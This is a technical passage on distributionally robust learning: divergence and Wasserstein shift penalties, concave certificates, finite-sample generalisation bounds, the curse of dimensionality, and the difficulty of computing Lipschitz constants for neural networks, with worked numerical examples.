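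It does take more data to make the robust error small. Let ε be the target for the robust error, and let d be the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the models in the class can label in every possible way. (It replaces ln|H| when the class is infinite.) If some model in the class makes no errors, Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that the number of cases needed is, up to a constant that depends on k,

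**max( 1/ε, r^(1/(k−1)) / ε^(k/(k−1)) ) × (d + ln(1/δ)).**

At k = 2, the second term is r/ε², so for a fixed radius and a small enough target, halving the target quadruples the data required instead of doubling it. This happens because the curve is steep near zero. With r = 0.02, a robust error of 1% requires an ordinary error of about 0.17%, but a robust error of 0.1% requires an ordinary error of about 0.0024%, which is about 72 times lower.

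If no model in the class is perfect, ε is the allowed excess over the best robust error in the class. Ordinary learning then needs a number of cases proportional to 1/ε². With reweighting, the exponent stays at 2 when k is 2 or more, although the number of cases still grows with the radius. When k is below 2, the exponent rises to k/(k − 1), which is 3 at k = 1.5. Ordinary training achieves these rates up to logarithmic factors, and matching lower bounds show that no method can do much better. For chi-squared, the best earlier upper bound, by Zhou and Liu in 2023, grew as 1/ε⁴.

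The results do not extend to KL, which allows the probability of rare events to increase far more. With a budget of 0.02, a one-in-a-million event can become a one-in-5,000 event at k = 2, but about a one-in-350 event under KL. To keep the robust error at 0.1% under KL, the ordinary error would have to be below one in a trillion. Aigner-Horev and colleagues leave the required sample size for KL as an open problem and suspect that it may grow faster than any power of 1/ε. Choosing KL for mathematical convenience therefore means making a strong assumption about how much more common rare failures can become.

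### Wasserstein distances that penalise long moves

The Wasserstein-2 distance squares the length of each move, averages the squares over the cheapest plan and takes the square root. Wasserstein-p does the same with pth powers and pth roots. Under Wasserstein-1, a share q of the cases can move a distance ρ/q, which is how a few extreme changes produced the full penalty of Lρ. Under Wasserstein-2, they can move only ρ/√q, so the risk rises by at most Lρ√q, which approaches zero as q does.

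For a small radius, the worst Wasserstein-2 shift instead moves many cases a little. Moving a case a short distance s straight uphill raises its loss by about s times the slope of the loss there. The average of s² can be at most ρ², and the best use of this allowance is to move each case in proportion to its slope. The risk then rises by about

**ρ × (root-mean-square slope of the loss under P).**

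For general p above 1, the average is the qth root of the mean qth power of the slope, with q = p/(p − 1). The result that Kuhn and colleagues state requires the slope itself to be Lipschitz, the loss to grow no faster than the pth power of distance over long moves, and certain averages of the slope to be finite. An average slope is often much smaller than L, the steepest slope anywhere. But the radius may be larger, as with the fog, which measures 0.20 in Wasserstein-1 and 0.45 in Wasserstein-2, so only the products of slope and radius are comparable.

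This first-order formula is not an upper bound. Kuhn and colleagues also give one that is, for differentiable losses on a convex set of cases. At p = 2, it adds ρ²/2 times the Lipschitz constant of the slope. Suppose a linear model with weights of total size b predicts a number, the loss is the squared error, and only the inputs can shift. If e is the root-mean-square error in training, the slope averages 2be, its Lipschitz constant is 2b², and the bound becomes

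**e² + 2ebρ + b²ρ² = (e + bρ)².**

The penalty has a linear and a quadratic term in the radius, a form that also occurs in bounds for in-context learning, where a model learns from examples in its prompt. With e = 0.2 and b = 0.5, a radius of 0.2 raises the squared error from 0.04 to 0.09, a penalty of 0.05. Doubling the radius to 0.4 raises the squared error to 0.16 and more than doubles the penalty, to 0.12.

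Under Wasserstein-1, the same squared loss has infinite robust risk at every positive radius ρ, because moving a share q of the probability a distance ρ/q adds about b²ρ²/q to the risk, which grows without limit as q shrinks. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, gives the general rule for a linear model whose weights are not all zero and whose loss is its absolute error raised to the power α. Under Wasserstein-p, the robust risk is infinite when p is less than α and finite otherwise.

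### A limit on how far every case may move

As p grows, a bound of ρ on the Wasserstein-p distance approaches a cap of ρ on how far any single case can move. Under that cap, the robust risk becomes the adversarial risk from the previous section, which is the highest loss within ρ of each case, averaged over the training distribution. Inputs altered this way to mislead a classifier are called adversarial examples. Chu notes that when the loss counts errors and labels stay fixed, the robust error on a training sample is the share of training cases that have a misclassified input within ρ.

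The choice of p can change the curve completely. Take again the loss that is zero up to z = 1 and then rises by 0.5 per unit, with all training cases at 0. The robust risk is:

| Radius ρ | Wasserstein-1 | Wasserstein-2 | Limit on every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The Wasserstein-1 curve is a straight line. The Wasserstein-2 curve starts as ρ²/8, so small shifts barely raise the risk. The mixing argument still applies, but it makes the curve concave in ρ² rather than in ρ. With a limit on how far each case can move, the curve stays flat until the cases can reach the slope. The straight line R(P) + Lρ remains a valid upper bound for all three, because a ball of a given radius shrinks as p grows.

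A limit on how far each case can move fits bounded sensor noise or deliberate tampering with inputs. It also fits the thin haze in the first table, but a ball large enough to include the snow must let every scene move ten units.

### Concave certificates

For Wasserstein-1, Chu replaces the straight line with a curve that follows the loss more closely. For each distance t, Chu finds the largest increase in loss from moving any one training case by at most t, then draws the lowest concave curve on or above all these values. Chu calls the curve's height at ρ the concave certificate and proves that the robust risk around the training sample is at most the empirical error plus this certificate.

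The proof follows the coupling argument. For every pair in a transport plan, the rise in loss is at most the height of the curve at the distance moved. Since the curve is concave, the average of the heights is at most the height at the average distance. If the loss is Lipschitz with constant L, the line Lt is a concave curve above all the values, so the certificate is never worse than Lρ. The certificate can also be finite when the loss has no Lipschitz constant, for instance when the loss is the square root of the error.

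For the hard sigmoid with all training cases at −3, the certificate equals the robust risk at every radius. It is somewhat less precise when training cases differ. If half of them are at 0 and half at −3, a radius of 2 raises the robust risk by 0.625, while the certificate bounds the increase at 0.667 and the straight line bounds it at 1.

The certificate uses the most vulnerable training case at each distance, so a few cases near a jump in the loss can make it much larger than the robust risk. If the brittle model has 10,000 evenly spread training cases, the nearest lies about 0.0001 from the jump in its loss, so at a radius of 0.02 the certificate is already 1, while the robust risk is only about 0.2.

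Finding the largest rise at every distance is usually intractable for a deep network. Chu's practical version, the adversarial score, gives each layer a concave curve that limits how far its output can move, then uses that limit as the input to the next layer's curve. The score is tighter than the straight line when layers saturate. A single sigmoid unit has a Lipschitz constant of 0.25, so when its input moves by 4, the straight line allows its output to change by 1, while the score allows 0.76. For ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, the score is the same straight line. The score is therefore no tighter for a network of linear and ReLU layers unless its final loss saturates.

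Chu tested the score on a network that predicts travel times to the centre of Madrid from map coordinates. The data were 1,000 random points on the road network, and the model had two layers of 16 tanh units, which saturate. For radii up to 0.001, the score was lower than the Lipschitz bound and flattened as the radius grew. A first-order estimate from the slope of the loss was more volatile during training and is not a guaranteed bound. All three measures rose as the training loss fell, so the network became more sensitive as its fit improved. Chu plots the certificates but reports no average improvement. The test covers only one very small network, so it gives little idea of the gain for a large one.

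A second experiment trained classifiers on 1,000 images of handwritten digits with small adversarial changes (radius 0 to 0.10), at sizes of 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, with ten runs per setting. Larger images did not consistently widen the gap between training and test accuracy, and a convolutional network sometimes had a wider gap at 196 pixels than at 3,136. This agrees with Chu's theory that input size need not add to the complexity of adversarial training, but the experiment did not test the shift penalty.

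### Matching the measure to the expected change

| Measure | Shape of the penalty | What must be known | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Linear: range of the loss × radius | Range of the loss; share of cases that may change | A small share of cases may become anything |
| Chi-squared divergence | At most √(rV) | Variance V of the loss in training | Familiar kinds of case become more or less common |
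| KL divergence | About √(2rV) for small r | Variance of the loss; how severe rare failures are | Small reweightings, if strong inflation of rare events is acceptable |
| Cressie–Read divergence, error counts | A curve in r that inflates rare errors most | Ordinary error rate; order k | Familiar cases, with a chosen limit on how far rare errors can grow |
| Wasserstein-1 | At most Lρ | Lipschitz constant L | New cases may appear, including a few extreme ones |
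| Wasserstein-1 with a concave certificate | Concave, never above Lρ | Largest rise in loss at each distance from the training cases | As above, when the loss saturates |
| Wasserstein-2 | ρ × root-mean-square slope, plus a quadratic term | Average slope; how fast the slope can change | Many moderate changes; squared-error losses |
| Limit on every case | Never falls; may be flat and then jump | Highest loss near each case | Bounded noise or tampering |

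## Adding the error from finite data

The shift penalty Lρ limits how far a model's risk can rise above R(P), its risk on the training distribution. A developer can compute only the empirical error on n training cases, and the complexity term bounds the gap between that error and R(P).

### Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound

Take a single model with losses between 0 and 1, fixed before anyone sees the sample. Its empirical error may be lower than its risk by luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often that happens. For every ε > 0,

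**the probability that R(P) ≥ empirical error + ε is at most e^(−2nε²).**

The proof applies an exponential to the shortfalls.

1. For each training case, let s be the risk minus the loss on that case. The average of s over the training distribution is zero. The empirical error is too low by ε exactly when the n values of s add up to nε.
2. Pick any λ > 0. If the sum reaches nε, then e^(λ × sum) reaches e^(λnε). A non-negative quantity with mean m reaches a level a with probability at most m/a, so the probability in question is at most the mean of e^(λ × sum) divided by e^(λnε).
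3. The cases are independent, so the mean of e^(λ × sum) is a product of n equal factors. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most e^(λ²/8) when the losses lie in an interval of length 1.
4. The probability is therefore at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε). The best choice, λ = 4ε, gives e^(−2nε²).

With 10,000 cases and a failure probability of 0.05, ε is 0.012. This value applies to a single model chosen in advance. Training uses the sample to choose a model, so the inequality has to hold for every candidate at the same time.

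The union bound extends it. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that any model in H has an empirical error too low by ε is at most |H| · e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the complexity term,

**ε = √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).**

In the running example, the term is 0.029 for a class of a million models, which is 0.017 more than for a single model. A class a thousand times larger would raise the term only to 0.034, because it depends on the class size only through its logarithm.

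The coupling proof shows that the robust risk of every model in H is at most R(P) + Lρ. Replacing R(P) with the empirical error plus ε gives the three-term bound. Because the first inequality is deterministic, the three-term bound fails only when the statistical bound on R(P) fails. If the models differ in sensitivity, the last term can use each model's own Lipschitz constant.

### What replaces ln|H| in an infinite class

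The union bound adds up failure probabilities as if no two models failed on the same sample. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) warns that the bound is likely to give very poor estimates for a large finite class and does not apply to an infinite one. A neural network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, but many members of that class behave almost identically, which better measures of complexity take into account.

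One is the VC dimension d, introduced above for error counts. Straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can separate three points that are not in a row in all eight ways, but cannot separate any set of four points in all sixteen ways. A class with VC dimension d can label n cases in at most (en/d)^d ways when n is at least d. The logarithm of this bound grows like d ln(n/d), so the complexity term is of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes the result as a relation between VC dimension, sample size, accuracy and confidence, in which a lower dimension allows improvements in the other three.

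VC bounds are hard to combine with the Wasserstein penalty, Lρ, because error counts usually have no finite Lipschitz constant. A developer can add a VC term to the total variation penalty, but the Wasserstein penalty requires a smoother loss.

Rademacher complexity handles smoother losses. Give each training case a random sign, +1 or −1, and find the model whose losses correlate best with the signs. The complexity is the average of that best correlation over all draws of the signs, so it measures how well the class can fit pure noise. For losses between 0 and 1,

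**R(P) ≤ empirical error + 2 × (Rademacher complexity) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).**

A class with one model has complexity zero, because the signs cancel on average. A class that can produce any pattern of zeros and ones on the sample has complexity 1/2, and the bound then exceeds 1 and gives no information. For Lipschitz losses, *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) also lists the standard fact that passing a model's outputs through a K-Lipschitz function multiplies the complexity by at most K. If we know only that the class has a million members, using complexity gives 0.065 in the running example, which is worse than the 0.029 from simple counting. Using complexity does better when many of the members are near-copies.

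Covering numbers make the idea of near-copies precise. The covering number at distance t is the fewest models needed to have one within t of every model in the class, where the distance between two models is the largest difference between their losses on any case. The finite-class bound applies to this smaller set. Every other model is within t of its nearest representative in both average loss on the sample and risk, so the bound for the whole class is larger by 2t. For example, if a model has ten parameters in a ball of radius 1, and moving the parameters by one unit changes the loss by at most 1, then the logarithm of the covering number at t = 0.001 is at most 10 × ln(2,001) = 76. With 10,000 cases, the complexity term is 0.063 + 0.002 = 0.065. *Bennett-type Generalization Bounds* (2013) notes that the classical bounds from covering numbers and from Rademacher complexity both shrink like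 n^(−1/2).

PAC-Bayes bounds use a prior, a probability distribution over models that the developer fixes before seeing the data. The union bound gives every model an equal share of the failure probability δ. If a model with prior weight w gets the share wδ instead, ln|H| becomes ln(1/w), which is smaller for models that the developer thought likely. The general version covers a trained distribution over models, called the posterior, and replaces ln|H| with the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, plus a small logarithmic term. If the prior gives equal weight to a million models and training ends with one of them, the divergence is 13.82, the same as ln|H|. If training ends with an equal mixture of 1,000 of them, the divergence is 6.91. However, the guarantee covers only the average risk of a model drawn at random from the posterior. Herceg and Antunes credit Dziugaite and Roy with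 using this approach to get the first non-vacuous bounds for deep neural networks, meaning bounds below the worst possible loss.

### Two places to centre the ball

The three-term bound uses a ball centred on P and a separate complexity term for the sampling error.

The other approach centres the ball on the distribution that gives each training case a weight of 1/n. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, showed that training against the worst distribution in such a ball often reduces to a finite convex program, and in many cases to a linear one.

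Suppose the radius r of the sample-centred ball is large enough for the ball to contain P. The worst risk over the ball is then at least R(P) for every model. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, point out that this argument needs no measure of the class's complexity and works even if its VC dimension is infinite. To cover a deployment shift of ρ as well, the developer enlarges the radius to r + ρ, since a distribution within ρ of P lies within r + ρ of the sample. For a loss with Lipschitz constant L, this gives

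**R(Q) ≤ empirical error + Lr + Lρ.**

The term Lr now takes the place of the complexity term. It doesn't depend on H because, by Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, L times the Wasserstein-1 distance from the sample to P equals the largest gap between sample average and true average over *all* L-Lipschitz functions. A ball that contains P therefore protects against sampling error in every L-Lipschitz loss, including losses that no candidate model has. In high dimensions, this protection requires either a large r or an extremely large sample.

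### The curse of dimensionality

Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, worked out how fast a sample approaches the distribution that it comes from. If P does not have very heavy tails, the average Wasserstein-1 distance between the sample and P is at most a constant times

- n^(−1/2) in one dimension,
- n^(−1/2) × ln(1 + n) in two dimensions,
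- n^(−1/d) in d dimensions, for d of 3 or more.

Their proof compares the sample with P at many scales. They divide the space into cubes, then repeatedly halve the cubes' sides. At each scale, they add up the differences between each cube's share of the sample and its true share under P, then multiply by the side of the cubes, which is roughly how far the misplaced probability has to move. The sample shares are accurate for large cubes, but once there are more than about n cubes, most contain at most one training case and the shares are mostly noise. In three or more dimensions, the total is dominated by the scale where this begins, at which the cubes have sides proportional to n^(−1/d).

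No better general rate is possible. If P is uniform on a cube and we cut the cube into n equal cells, about 37% of the cells contain no training case. Each cell's side is proportional to n^(−1/d), and much of the probability in an empty cell has to move a comparable distance to reach a training case.

*Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) gives an example of how the number of points needed grows with dimension. About 100 points spaced 0.01 apart cover an interval of length 1, but a grid with the same spacing in a five-dimensional unit cube needs about 10 billion. Richard Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. The table shows its effect on n^(−1/d), leaving out the constant.

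| Dimensions | n^(−1/d) at 10,000 cases | n^(−1/d) at 10 million cases | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.046 | 0.0046 | 8 times as much |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1,024 times as much |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.85 | about 10³⁰ times as much |

In ten dimensions, with L = 0.5 and 10,000 cases, Lr would be about 0.20 if the constant were 1, while the complexity term for a million models is 0.029.

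A guarantee also needs a radius that holds with high probability, not just on average. For light-tailed data in three or more dimensions, the chance that the distance reaches r, for r up to 1, is at most c₁ · exp(−c₂ n r^d). *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) restates the radius that follows from setting this equal to δ:

**r = ( ln(c₁/δ) / (c₂n) )^(1/d).**

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and on the tails of P, so the developer has to assume something about P before calculating r. If cases include labels, d counts the label as well as the inputs.

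*The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) works out the consequences for controllers of linear systems with quadratic costs. When the radius is small, the robust controller's true cost exceeds that of the best possible controller by an amount that grows at most linearly with the radius. But the number of samples needed for the ball to contain the true distribution scales as the radius to the power −d. If the radius is chosen this way, halving the bound on the extra cost in ten dimensions again takes about a thousand times as much data.

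The rate is much better for some distributions. If driving scenes come in two kinds, clear and foggy, that are one unit apart, the distance from the sample to P is the error in the sample's share of foggy scenes. With 10% fog and 10,000 cases, that error is typically about 0.003, and it shrinks like n^(−1/2) however many pixels each image has. *Concentration of the empirical measure in Wasserstein distance* (2026) gives bounds that use the covering dimension of the data, which can be much lower than the number of coordinates when the data lie close to a low-dimensional surface.

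### Reaching the n^(−1/2) rate

The sample-centred ball does not have to contain P to give a valid bound on R(P). For each candidate model, it only has to contain some distribution under which that model's risk is at least R(P). Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues used this observation to escape the curse for linear models. They assume light-tailed data, a Lipschitz loss, and weights that are neither too large nor too close to zero. For a large enough sample, a radius proportional to

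**√( (ln(1/δ) + d ln n) / n )**

is then sufficient, where d is the number of inputs. Apart from the logarithm, halving it takes four times the data in any dimension. The dimension still affects the size of the radius, and the lower limit on the weights is restrictive for classification. For regression it holds automatically, because the error always depends on the label with a weight of −1.

Gao, in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extended the rate to more general losses. The main assumption is a transport inequality: for some constant τ and every distribution Q,

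**W₁(Q, P) ≤ √( τ × KL divergence of Q from P ).**

The reasoning behind the rate is roughly as follows. For the sample average of an L-Lipschitz loss to be wrong by ε, the sample must resemble a distribution Q at a distance of at least ε/L from P. By the transport inequality, the KL divergence of Q from P is then at least ε²/(τL²). The chance that n cases drawn from P resemble Q falls like e^(−n × divergence). For a single model, then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

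**R(P) ≤ empirical error + L × √( τ ln(1/δ) / n ).**

The sampling error now has the same form as the shift penalty, a Lipschitz constant times a radius. Every distribution on a space of diameter D satisfies the inequality with τ = 2D². With D = 1, L = 0.5 and 10,000 cases, the allowance for sampling error is 0.012, the same as the figure from Hoeffding's inequality for one model.

Gao then uses the union bound for finite classes, and covering numbers or a localised form of Rademacher complexity for infinite ones. The radius stays of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, with a remaining error of order 1/n. For some linear models, localised Rademacher complexity removes the dependence on dimension.

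Gao expresses the Wasserstein-1 result as a worst case over the sample-centred ball by assuming that cases can lie arbitrarily far apart and that the loss grows at its full rate L over long distances. The worst case then equals the empirical error plus L times the radius, as it did for the convex losses discussed earlier. The growth assumption excludes every non-constant bounded loss, including those in the running example. It can also fail for unbounded losses, as in Gao's example of a shop that bears one cost for each unsold item and another for each item it runs out of. This loss has two slopes, and Gao restores the guarantee by multiplying the radius by the ratio of the larger cost to the smaller.

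Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, removed the leftover error. They use a version of Wasserstein-2 and prove that the worst case over the sample-centred ball is itself an upper bound on R(P). The radius must be at least of order n^(−1/2) and no larger than a limit that barely depends on n. The assumptions are stricter than Gao's in other respects. Cases must lie in a bounded convex region, and losses must be twice differentiable with well-behaved derivatives. No model's loss may be almost flat across the data, because a larger radius would then add almost nothing to its worst case. For the full range of radii, they also assume that losses fall away regularly from their maximum.

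The radius need not shrink to zero, so the same guarantee can cover a shift in deployment. If sampling error accounts for rₙ of the ball's radius r, the guarantee extends to every distribution within √(r(r − rₙ)) of P. For example, with r = 0.2 and rₙ = 0.05, it covers shifts of up to 0.17.

*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) dropped the need for smooth losses. Its theorem covers networks with ReLU units and allows other continuous transport costs. It requires a compact space of cases, which for numerical data means closed and bounded, and a compact class of continuous losses whose covering numbers do not grow too fast. It also requires a positive critical radius. At this radius, the worst-case risk of some model in the class reaches that model's maximum loss over all cases, so larger balls give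 no useful information about it.

For a large enough sample, the guarantee holds for any radius above α/√n, where α does not depend on n. There is also a proven bound in the other direction for Wasserstein-1 and L-Lipschitz losses. If the radius r is well below the critical one, the worst case over the sample-centred ball exceeds R(P) by at most L(r + α/√n).

The constant α is large. It contains the factor 48 and depends on 1/λ, where λ is a lower limit on the penalty in the duality formula. Because λ cannot exceed L/2, α grows as the losses become less sensitive. With L = 0.5 and a highest loss of 1, α is more than 1,900 at δ = 0.05, even if the class has no complexity. Reducing the required radius to 0.2 would then take more than 90 million training cases. Le and Malick list sharper constants as a possible improvement. At present, the theorem establishes a rate, but simple counting gives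 far better numbers for a finite class.

Their radius limits the average transport cost, so when the cost is squared distance, a radius of order n^(−1/2) corresponds to a distance of order n^(−1/4). Halving that distance requires sixteen times as much data. Azizian and colleagues get the faster rate in this case.

### Bounds for a fixed radius

Li and colleagues observe that most bounds for sample-centred balls require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. That is reasonable if the radius only has to cover sampling error, but a guarantee against a shift in deployment needs a fixed radius.

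Lee and Raginsky train a model by minimising the worst risk over a ball of radius ρ around the sample, then compare its robust risk around P with the lowest that any model in the class could achieve. For Wasserstein-1, with L-Lipschitz losses between 0 and 1 on a space of diameter D, the excess is at most

**48C/√n + 48LD/√n + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )**

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here C combines the covering numbers at all distances into a single figure. The radius does not appear. By duality, finding the worst shift comes down to choosing the penalty λ, and for L-Lipschitz losses the best λ lies between 0 and L whatever the radius. The covering numbers compare losses on every possible case, including cases that never occur in training, because a shift may move probability there.

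More data therefore brings the trained model's robust risk closer to the lowest in its class, but that lowest risk is still high if every model in the class is fragile. The constants again make the bound loose. With L = 0.5, D = 1 and 10,000 cases, the second term alone is 0.24.

Lee and Raginsky also prove a version in which only one model needs a well-behaved loss. It covers choices like the one between the dull model and the brittle model, since comparing the brittle model with the dull one is enough to reject it. One term in that bound grows as the radius shrinks, because a very small ball may not reveal the brittleness.

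An and Gao (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization*, instead bound the difference between a model's worst risk around the sample and its worst risk around P. Their bound is the sum of the usual sampling-error terms (twice the Rademacher complexity and a term in √(ln(1/δ)/n)) and extra terms that grow with the radius. The extra terms vanish as the radius goes to zero, but at a fixed radius some of them remain as n grows. The result is therefore most useful for very small shifts, such as slight tampering with inputs.

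For Wasserstein distances of order above 1, one extra term is the radius times the Rademacher complexity of the losses' slopes. The penalty for a small shift measured this way depends on an average slope under P, as in the Wasserstein-2 formula above. A developer has to estimate that average from the sample, and the extra term allows for the estimation error.

### A three-term theorem for controllers

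Herceg and Antunes centre the ball on P and keep the terms for sampling and shift apart. Each case Z in their theorem is everything random that affects one run of a controller K, such as a sequence of disturbances. The theorem has four conditions:

- The n training runs are independent draws from the training distribution.
- The developer fixes a prior over controllers before seeing the data.
- The loss of each controller K is Lipschitz in Z, with its own constant L(K).
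- The loss of each controller K is sub-Gaussian with its own constant σ(K). This means that the average of e^(λ × (loss − risk)) is at most e^(λ²σ(K)²/2) for every λ.

The last condition replaces the requirement that losses lie between 0 and 1. A loss in that range satisfies the condition with σ = 1/2, which step 3 of Hoeffding's proof uses. Many unbounded losses also satisfy it.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds for every posterior at once, where each average is over controllers drawn from the posterior:

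**average robust risk ≤ average empirical error + average of L(K)ρ + √( 2 × average of σ(K)² × (KL + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1) )**

KL is the divergence of the posterior from the prior. With σ = 1/2, a divergence of 13.82 and the running example's sample, the complexity term is 0.036, above the 0.029 from counting.

The proof first uses Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality to bound the robust risk of each controller K by R(K) + L(K)ρ, where R(K) is its risk on the training distribution. Averaging over the posterior preserves this inequality. The proof then uses an existing PAC-Bayes theorem for sub-Gaussian losses to bound the average of R(K) by the average empirical error plus the complexity term, and substitutes this bound into the averaged inequality.

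Earlier PAC-Bayes work on control used divergences to account for shift, which enlarged the complexity term by the same amount for every controller. Here the penalty depends on the controller, so training can reduce it by choosing a less sensitive one.

For linear systems, Herceg and Antunes calculate both constants, L(K) and σ(K). The states and control inputs over a whole run are linear functions of the disturbances, so one matrix M converts the disturbances into a vector that holds a weighted record of the run. The loss is the length of this vector, and L(K) is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. If the disturbances are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, then σ(K) = s × L(K). A controller that damps disturbances better therefore lowers both the shift penalty and the complexity term.

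Their experiment uses a double integrator, the toy model of position and velocity from the first section. The starting state and ten steps of disturbances make up a vector of 22 numbers, each with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02 in training. They set ρ = 0.08 and δ = 0.05, fitted a normal distribution over controllers by minimising the bound, and repeated this for several sample sizes. For comparison, they also set ρ = 0, which gives the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound. For the test, they shifted the mean of the disturbances by an amount within the radius.

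Moving the mean of a distribution by some distance changes the distribution by exactly that distance in Wasserstein-1. A disturbance vector in training typically has a length of about 0.09, so a shift of 0.08 is nearly as large as the disturbances themselves. But if the shift is spread evenly over the vector's 22 numbers, each moves by only 0.017, which is less than one standard deviation.

The complexity term shrank as the number of training runs grew, but the shift penalty remained. The optimiser had to balance this penalty against the empirical error. The ordinary bound failed at every sample size, while the robust bound held. Controllers trained with the shift penalty had a lower loss on the shifted disturbances than those trained without it. Herceg and Antunes report the same pattern for other values of ρ.

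If the controllers in the posterior are about equally sensitive, then with s = 0.02 and ρ = 0.08 the shift penalty should be larger than the complexity term once n − 1 exceeds (KL + ln(n/δ))/8. For a KL divergence of 100, that takes about 15 training runs.

The test covers one simple system and one kind of shift, which the researchers chose to lie inside the radius, so it gives no evidence about how large real shifts are. It does show the advantage of centring the ball on P. If they had centred the ball on the sample and made it large enough to contain the true distribution, its radius would have shrunk at the general rate for 22 dimensions, n^(−1/22), and halving it would have taken about four million times as many runs.

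## Estimating the Lipschitz constant and the shift radius

Herceg and Antunes could calculate each controller's Lipschitz constant from a single matrix because their system was linear, and they chose the shift radius themselves. An engineer who deploys a deep network has to estimate both. Provable values of L are often far too high. Estimates of ρ can also be far too high, or they can miss a dangerous shift.

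### Multiplying layer norms

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers, activation functions and final loss gives an upper bound on L. The constants multiply because the network applies these functions one after another. If one function stretches the distance between any two inputs by at most a factor a, and the next by at most b, the two together stretch it by at most ab. For a linear layer, the constant is the norm of its matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector.

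*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) collects the constants for this calculation. The constant is 1 for ReLU, 1/4 for the sigmoid, and 1/2 for softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Some earlier papers used 1 for the sigmoid or for softmax. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, using 1/4 instead of 1 lowers the bound by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million. If a layer adds its output to its own input, as transformer layers do, the combined constant is at most 1 plus the layer's constant.

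Layer norms slightly above 1 compound with depth. If each of fifty layers has a norm of 1.1, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. At a shift radius ρ of 0.2, the penalty would be about 23, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Once ρ passes about 0.0085, the penalty alone exceeds 1 and the bound gives no information.

The true constant may be much lower, because one layer may shrink the differences between inputs that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose each layer maps two numbers to two numbers. Odd-numbered layers multiply the first number by 1.1 and the second by 0.5, and even-numbered layers do the reverse. Every layer has a norm of 1.1, so the product is again 117. But each pair of consecutive layers multiplies both numbers by 0.55, so the whole network shrinks every difference to 0.55²⁵, about 0.0000003, of its original size. Real networks are less extreme,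 but *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that the product of norms is usually too loose to be useful for them as well.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A ReLU network is linear for a fixed pattern of active units (those with positive inputs), so its slope is easy to calculate. Jordan and Dimakis (*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, 2020) showed that for almost all ReLU networks, the exact Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope over all patterns that some input can produce. A network with 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) patterns.

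A cleverer search cannot avoid this difficulty in every case, because the problem is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every network would also solve many famous problems for which nobody knows a fast method, such as max-cut, the problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups.

We can turn max-cut into a question about L by building a network from any connected graph, with each edge given a direction. The network has one input for each edge and one ReLU unit for each vertex. Each unit adds the inputs for the edges that start at its vertex and subtracts the inputs for those that end there. The network's output is the sum of the units' outputs.

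When some group of units is active, a line with both ends in the group contributes +1 and −1 to the slope, which cancel. A line with neither end in the group contributes nothing, and a line with exactly one end in the group contributes +1 or −1. The squared length of the slope is therefore the number of lines between the group and the rest of the units. Each division of the units into two non-empty groups occurs for some input, so L² equals the answer to the max-cut problem.

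For a triangle, the best division cuts two of the three lines, so L = √2, or about 1.41. Each of the two layers has a norm of √3, so multiplying the norms gives a bound of 3, which is more than twice the exact constant even with only three hidden units.

### Local constants, averages and networks with a known constant

A local Lipschitz constant covers only the pairs of cases within some region, such as the neighbourhood of a training case, and is often much lower than the global constant, which covers every pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that certificates based on local information are stronger but usually take more computation.

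A local Lipschitz constant is enough if each case can move by at most ρ. Wasserstein-1 limits only the average movement, so a few cases may move far, and L must hold everywhere they could reach. Under Wasserstein-2, an average slope gives only an estimate for small shifts.

One way to estimate L is to measure the slope at many sampled inputs and extrapolate to the steepest, as a score called CLEVER does. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, CLEVER comes close to the true distance at which a classifier starts to fail, but it provides no certificate. If the samples miss the steepest place, the estimate of L may be too low and the bound may be false.

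Engineers can also build a network whose Lipschitz constant they know in advance. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so its norm is exactly 1. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to produce such matrices during training. With orthogonal layers and ReLU units, the product of norms is 1 at any depth. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) applies this approach to image networks. However, the constraint limits what the network can learn.

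### Tight certificates for ReLU networks and transformers

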